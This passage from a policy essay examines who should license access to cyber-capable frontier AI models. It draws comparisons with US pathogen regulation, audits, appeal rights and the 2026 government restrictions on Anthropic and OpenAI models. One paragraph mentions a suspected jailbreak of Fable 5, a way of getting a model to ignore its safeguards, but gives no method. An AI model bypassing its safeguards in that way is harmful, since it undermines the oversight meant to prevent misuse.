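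Storage that the customer controls, as in Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is the most promising reply. The developer would no longer hold a central collection of its customers' security flaws, and a court or a thief would have to go to each customer separately. The arrangement has the same weakness that GAO found in the pathogen program, because an investigator would have to ask the suspect's employer for the evidence. Texas A&M's officials did not answer when they were asked a direct question. Customer-controlled storage suits customers with a separate security department, which can keep the records away from the people who use the model, but in a five-person firm the same people would use the model and keep the records.

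Developers are also limited in how much retention they can require, because a firm can switch to an open-weight model. Strict retention makes most sense for the strongest offensive access, where closed models still have enough of a lead to justify some loss of privacy.

### What outside inspectors would add

For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues interviewed experts and examined seven US programs that enforce security rules in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a successful program needs an institution with the authority and expertise to run it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties, and that compliance suffers when any of these is weak.

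The study covers how developers protect their own models, but its four elements also apply to how they supervise users. Anthropic has written clear requirements for its users, and withdrawing access is a strong penalty. Verification is the weak element because it relies heavily on the firm's own attestations.

The study compares four ways to organize oversight. The ratings are the researchers' judgments, not measurements.

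| Approach | How it checks compliance | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Audits, in-person inspections, government penetration tests, whistleblower reports | High | High |
| Authorization to sell to federal agencies | Outside auditors, regular scans, incident reports | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Outside auditors, regular scans, incident reports | Medium to low | Low |
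| Self-regulation with government help | No common checks | Low | Low |

Government inspectors could not visit every approved AI user. At the select agent program's 2024 rate, 10,000 approved organizations would need about 8,500 inspections a year. Even the select agent program has struggled to keep up with growth. GAO reported in 2009 that the number of high-containment laboratories registered with CDC rose from 415 to 1,362 between 2004 and 2008, while the number of inspectors rose from 25 to 28. That raised the load from about 17 laboratories per inspector to 49, and nobody evaluated how it affected the quality of inspections.

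A small random sample would still be very useful. Suppose 10% of Red Team organizations have falsely attested to one of their controls. If auditors visit 30 organizations chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is among the offenders is

1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%.

If all 30 pass their audits, the developer has good evidence that fewer than one in ten license holders have lied, provided the auditors can recognize a false attestation. Thirty audits a year is affordable for a company of Anthropic's size. Mitch and colleagues recommend matching requirements to an organization's risk and capacity, so for a small testing firm the audit could be a video call and a look at its device settings.

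Outside inspectors would be even more useful at the developers. Nobody outside can now tell whether reviewers read the flagged sessions, whether they treat large customers more leniently than small ones, or how many organizations work without data retention. An inspector could take 200 flags from the past month and trace how each was handled. The developer would still do the daily review, but its staff would know that someone might check their decisions.

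Inspectors also need tips from people inside, because an employee may know about misuse that no visit or log would reveal. The government's confidential lines for concerns about select agents have received no more than five reports a year since 2015, so a similar line for AI users would probably receive few too. But it would be cheap, and it might deter managers from telling staff to ignore a missing authorization letter. RAND includes whistleblower protection only in its government-enforced model, but a developer's terms could already bar approved organizations from punishing anyone who reports misuse.

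## Who grants the license and how a refusal is challenged

A developer that vets security firms has a conflict of interest, because a firm it rejects may be a competitor and a firm it approves becomes a paying customer. The US government took over part of this vetting during 2026, but its agencies also break into computers, so it has a conflict too. Pathogen regulators have had a similar problem for two decades, because they license laboratories that their own agencies run.

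### A regulator with laboratories of its own

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) decides who may work with most select agents and also works with them itself. In 2014 its laboratories had two serious accidents. In one, in June, staff at a bioterrorism laboratory in Atlanta treated anthrax bacteria with acid to kill them, waited 24 hours to see whether any grew, and passed the samples to colleagues in less protected rooms. A week later someone found live anthrax growing on one of the test plates. CDC offered antibiotics to dozens of employees, none of whom fell ill.

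Earlier that year CDC's influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with H5N1, a far deadlier one, and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory. Scientists discovered the mistake in May, but CDC's director did not hear of it until July. The director then closed both CDC laboratories and temporarily stopped shipments from the agency's high-containment laboratories.

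GAO, Congress's audit office, later asked whether a program could fairly regulate the agency that houses it. Its *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017) says a regulator should be structurally separate from the organizations it oversees. At the end of 2016, CDC oversaw 238 of the 276 registered laboratories, and the Department of Agriculture's animal and plant health service, APHIS, oversaw the rest. APHIS also owns registered laboratories.

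The two agencies had tried to solve the problem by inspecting each other. They agreed in 2012 that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in 2015 that CDC would lead inspections of all Department of Agriculture laboratories. APHIS then led at least three inspections of the department's laboratories, including one that APHIS owned. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the 2015 agreement.

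Enforcement was also uneven. From 2003 through 2016 the program suspended or revoked ten registrations, only one of them a federal laboratory's. Ten cases are too few to prove favoritism. But the program referred several laboratories to investigators for failing to kill pathogens completely, and did not refer those of CDC's parent department for two such incidents in 2014. That department's inspector general also doesn't fine federal laboratories, partly because the government would be paying itself. Timothy Persons, the GAO chief scientist who directed the study, told the Center for Public Integrity (2017) that an agency can't keep switching between the roles of operator and regulator.

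Program officials argued that being inside CDC gave inspectors access to its scientists, money and emergency staff. That access helped them respond quickly in 2015, when live anthrax from Dugway turned up around the world. The arrangement also created a conflict of interest, because CDC inspectors kept joining inspections of CDC laboratories when APHIS lacked their knowledge of human diseases.

GAO made 11 recommendations, none of which would have moved the program out of the two agencies. According to GAO, the agencies had carried out all 11 by September 2020. Staff now check before and after each inspection that neither agency leads inspections of its own laboratories. This procedure is narrower than the 2015 agreement, however, because it requires CDC to lead only for laboratories that APHIS owns, not for the whole Department of Agriculture. An outside review in 2019 made eight more recommendations,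 and an independent board is supposed to keep reassessing the risk.

Britain's regulator is the Health and Safety Executive, which runs none of the laboratories it oversees. It is not independent of outside interests, however, because its board includes people from industry and trade unions. Switzerland needed a smaller change, because only one laboratory there came under the same hierarchy as its regulator. The Swiss permanently handed inspections of that laboratory to another jurisdiction.

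### What a refused scientist can do

US administrative law generally requires an agency that denies an application to briefly state why. When a scientist is denied access to select agents, the reason is usually one of the listed disqualifiers, such as a conviction. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review*, the scientist has 180 days to appeal to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. An institution has only 30 days to challenge the denial, suspension or revocation of its registration.

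Individuals used to have 30 days to challenge a refusal too. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review* (2005), a refusal based on the Attorney General's finding also went back to the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI, for review. Getting an old court file from another state can easily take 30 days, so the longer period is a real improvement.

The Secretary's answer counts as final agency action, so the scientist can challenge it in federal court. The U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* lets the Secretary, and later a judge, consider evidence without showing it to the scientist if revealing it could harm national security or an investigation. A judge who thinks the scientist needs to answer that evidence can have the government supply a summary or a version with the sensitive parts removed. Secret evidence matters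 most to people refused on suspicion of terrorism or spying, because they have no court record to correct.

Appeals also show a licensor how often it is wrong. Six of the first 72 people the FBI restricted won their appeals, so at least one refusal in 12 was a mistake. The true rate may have been higher, because most of the 72 never appealed.

AI users have much weaker rights. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, and OpenAI's Daybreak offers no appeal. The duties that bind federal agencies do not bind private companies, and a contract that leaves access to the company's "sole discretion" gives a customer little basis to challenge a refusal. Users also gain no rights when the government joins in the decision. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no right anyone can enforce in court against the United States.

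### The June order and the ban that followed

The June 2 order lets the government have a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026). Participating developers work with the government to select the partners, but the law firm notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice.

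Ten days later, on June 12, the government took a much harsher step. The Commerce Department used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from two models Anthropic had already released, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5, the general-use version of the Mythos models, had launched only on June 9. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality, and US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

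*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense research institute RUSI, describes the directive as based on concern about emerging technologies essential to national security and on a disagreement over a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, accused Anthropic of recklessness in releasing Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

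Alex Stamos, the security executive who later reviewed Cathedral's report on Anthropic, disagreed. He had read an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risk beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. His comments appear in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Outsiders can't settle this disagreement because the government did not publish its evidence. But a nationality rule was a poor remedy for a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works equally well for Americans.

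On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Restoring the stronger model first makes sense if the worry was a jailbreak, though critics found it odd. Mythos 5 went to vetted organizations, so it relied less on its safeguards than Fable 5, which was offered to the public. Commerce lifted the remaining controls at the start of July, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*).

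The ban lasted 19 days and ended through negotiation. Anthropic could have appealed within the Commerce Department, but its prospects in court would have been poor because Congress exempted export controls from the general law under which courts review agencies. A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded their powers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Judicial review of agency action* also lets the department show a judge classified evidence in secret. A laboratory that CDC suspends therefore has clearer legal rights than Anthropic had in June. Anthropic's advantage was that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was willing to talk to it, whereas a startup with 20 employees might not have gotten a meeting in 19 days.

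The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the ban a stark contradiction of the June 2 order, which disclaims mandatory licensing. That is a fair political criticism, but the legal contradiction is less clear. The order says only that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing. It doesn't stop officials from using the export laws, so the word "voluntary" does not protect a developer from a ban.

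### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 returned, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol and limited it to about 20 customers, none of whom it named. O'Brien reports that only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the model. OpenAI itself said only that the government had asked for a limited preview and that it had shared the partners' participation with officials. OpenAI could have shared the list without needing their consent, and the public record doesn't show whether officials ever removed anyone from it. OpenAI released the model widely on July 9, after the administration cleared it.

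The preview lasted only 13 days, so a customer left out lost little, but it shows a problem with a hand-picked list. The firms left out had not applied, because there was nowhere public to apply. Since nobody had refused them, they had no decision to challenge and no stated reason to dispute.

Reports in July suggested that the arrangement would become permanent. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays a CNBC story, attributed to two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic's and OpenAI's partner lists would now need government approval. Gold Eagle, the new clearinghouse for software flaws, would handle the approvals. Quartz (2026) also relies on CNBC for its account, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

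The White House disputed the story. An official told CNBC that companies take part voluntarily and that the government gives no "approvals for AI releases". As reported, that denial covers the release of models, but not whether officials approve the customers who get a model before release. The June order already gave the government a part in choosing those customers. The CNBC story is therefore plausible, but no published document confirms it.

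### Rules that applicants cannot read

The administration discussed its voluntary framework with companies at the White House on August 4 but did not publish it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported two days later that smaller AI laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. Much of the industry did not know who the trusted partners were.

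Later that month the deputy director of the National Security Agency (NSA) said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, though companies did not know how to get it. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner listed access to it among the open questions.

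By December, developers licensed most vetted users under the published or partly published rules described earlier. The government's role is clearest for the top tier. Anthropic reviews applications for its Specialized tier, which covers attacks on critical infrastructure, with the US government. Anthropic doesn't say whether officials can veto an applicant, what they check, or whether a rejected applicant learns if the objection came from Anthropic or the government. An applicant whom the government blocked by mistake, perhaps because a company with a similar name is under sanctions, could keep reapplying and being rejected without learning why.

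### The arguments over who decides

The administration presents the order as a way to help defenders. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists its aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of critical infrastructure and continued American leadership in AI. Sacks added that Anthropic had brought the scrutiny on itself by telling Washington in April that it had in effect built a cyber weapon. That is reasonable, because a company that warns its model is too dangerous to release can't expect the government to let it decide who gets access. The government can also search police and intelligence files that a developer can't.

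Sacks has also argued against too much control. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, he wrote that America would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in rules that other countries ignored.

The developers accepted government review but wanted it to be temporary. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch bad news. Anthropic said it was pleased to have Mythos 5 partly restored and would work with the government to expand access. Both companies had financial reasons to object, since they were considering going public and a delayed launch costs them revenue. That doesn't make the objection wrong, especially as the restricted customers included defenders.

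Critics of the secrecy come from several political camps. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a generally right-leaning group that favors technological progress, argues that the order really created an involuntary preapproval system. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that rules for the most important technology in the world can't be both secret and voluntary.

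Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, writes that under secret rules, officials could make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democratic National Committee without anyone knowing. Nothing suggests that this happened, but voters, judges and rejected applicants could not rule it out. Publishing the criteria and the list of partners would make it much harder to do.

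Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a power to restrict a model temporarily. He wants Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Scientists already have similar rights when CDC refuses them access to anthrax, but without the role for Congress.

Responsible Advanced Access, a proposal by four Comcast employees published by Aspen Digital, compares early access to cyber-capable models with the disclosure of software flaws. In the early years of computer security, researchers published flaws without warning, and some companies denied the flaws or treated researchers as criminals. Shared conventions for reporting flaws reduced the chaos without a licensing agency. The proposal calls for similar conventions to decide who gets a model first.

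The proposal warns that no single developer knows all the software that power companies, banks and telephone networks run, so a private guest list will leave gaps. It also warns that companies left out will suspect favoritism and that selective access can distort competition. Public rules should therefore answer five questions:

- who is eligible, and how they apply
- what participants must do, such as handling the model securely and sharing what they learn
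- in what order organizations get access, and how quickly it expands
- who brings the parties together
- who sets the terms of use and the penalties for breaking them

Disclosure offers the least guidance on the hardest part of the problem, ranking the claims to a model, because a flaw has an obvious first recipient, the software's maker, and a model does not. The proposal suggests ranking organizations by how much harm their disruption would cause, which is sensible but would also put a company like Comcast near the front. One of the committees it suggests as a convener advises the president on telecommunications, and one of the four led a working group for that committee. The proposal also doesn't cover what a rejected applicant can do, though adding an appeal would be easy.

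Developers no longer decide alone who gets early access. If the government also approves the list of recipients, public rules have to bind the government too, and an industry convention can't do that.

### Developer, government or independent body

| | Developer | Government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Knows the model and can see how customers use it | Has police and intelligence files | Needs information from both |
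| Conflicts of interest | Sells access and competes with some applicants | Hacks, buys AI and has political disputes with developers | Fewer, though it may come to depend on industry for money or staff |
| Speed | Days to weeks | 13 and 19 days for the two disputes in June, but sometimes over a year for pathogen laboratories | Slow to create, then depends on its staff |
| Accountability | Contract, reputation and customers who leave | Courts and Congress in principle, but the June order adds no rights | Whatever its founding law or charter provides |

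No single licensor would have all the knowledge needed to vet a firm, which is a reason for licensors to cooperate. Only the developer can see that an approved firm's requests have changed, and only the government can know that a foreign intelligence service owns the firm through a shell company. An independent body could hire experts, but it would need the developer's logs and the government's files to do much more than check certificates.

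The government has its own conflict of interest, which has received little attention. The NSA decides which models count as covered, and it also breaks into foreign computers through unpatched flaws. Any trusted partner that uses a new model to fix its software may close a hole the agency relies on, so the NSA has a reason to delay partners' access or keep the list of partners short. There is no public evidence that it has done either, and it also has a duty to protect American systems.

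The dispute with Anthropic is a more visible conflict. The Pentagon had labeled the company a national security risk after it raised concerns about the use of AI in war, and Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. A government in a lawsuit with a company will struggle to persuade people that it judges the company's models neutrally. Trump has also suggested that the government own a stake in leading AI companies. The government would then profit from some of the companies it regulates, a stronger version of the problem GAO found at CDC.

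A developer's conflicts of interest are commercial. Anthropic, for example, sells a security scanner and also decides which security firms may use its strongest models to build a better one. The Swiss solution would work here. The developer could send only the applications that create a conflict to an outside reviewer and handle the thousands of ordinary ones itself.

Speed matters more for AI models than for pathogens, because open models catch up with a given closed model in about four to seven months. If the government uses its full 30 days while trusted partners wait, it uses up between a seventh and a quarter of the defenders' head start. The loss is much smaller if the review runs while the developer is still finishing its own tests. In the pathogen program, some laboratories have waited a year or more for approval of major changes to their facilities, and one lost a research grant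 while it waited. A licensor that slow would be useless for AI models. GAO also found that 27% of CDC's inspection reports in 2016 missed their 30-day target, mainly because inspectors had too much work.

Appeals must be equally quick. A 180-day filing period would last longer than the advantage the applicant wanted. A second reviewer not involved in the first decision could look at a disputed case within two weeks, and most disputes would probably depend on one document. Longer proceedings would still be useful for people the licensor accuses of misuse, since an accusation can damage a career even after the model is out of date.

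Accountability is the best argument for an independent body. It could publish its criteria and error rate, and hear appeals from applicants to several developers so each company would not need its own tribunal. A body that only heard appeals would need fewer people than one that issued every license. Developers could set up the body by contract without waiting for Congress, but it could not overrule the government. Only a law could give applicants a right to challenge an official who keeps them off a list.

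### Allies and small defenders

On June 2, Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing, adding organizations from more than 15 countries. Ten days later, a US government directive barred foreigners from the newest models, cutting off foreign defenders. A hospital or power company abroad had no American court or member of Congress to turn to. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) examines what this means for countries that depend on American models and want more control over their own AI. The lesson for such countries is to avoid relying for essential defenses on a service that a foreign government can shut off at short notice. Open-weight models, including Chinese ones, are the obvious backup.

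Governments allied with the United States don't know whether they qualify either. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner also asked whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Britain's AI Security Institute has published tests of recent OpenAI models, but these don't show whether it can still get models before release.

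Allied governments could help with vetting. The FBI's list of background searches for access to select agents includes the police records of only one foreign country, Canada. US officials would have similar trouble checking a Dutch water company, but the Dutch government would not. An ally could vouch for its own hospitals and utilities and accept responsibility for supervising them, while the United States kept the right to refuse. Refused organizations would also have an authority in their own country to complain to. This would work only with governments that the United States trusts not to secretly add their own hackers to the list of approved users.

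Small American defenders are formally in a better position. The June order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". But A&O Shearman advises companies that want trusted-partner status to approach the responsible agencies early. A large bank can pay a law firm to do that, while a rural hospital may have one person running both its computers and its phones.

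Putting the hospital on the list wouldn't help it much, because it depends on outside suppliers for much of the work of running the model, checking what it finds and installing the fixes. It would gain more if its software maker and the company that manages its network had early access. Officials could therefore ask each candidate how many small organizations it protects, and favor a regional firm that serves 200 clinics over another large bank with its own security department. The government could publish that criterion without revealing anything secret, and a firm left off the list could at least dispute the count.
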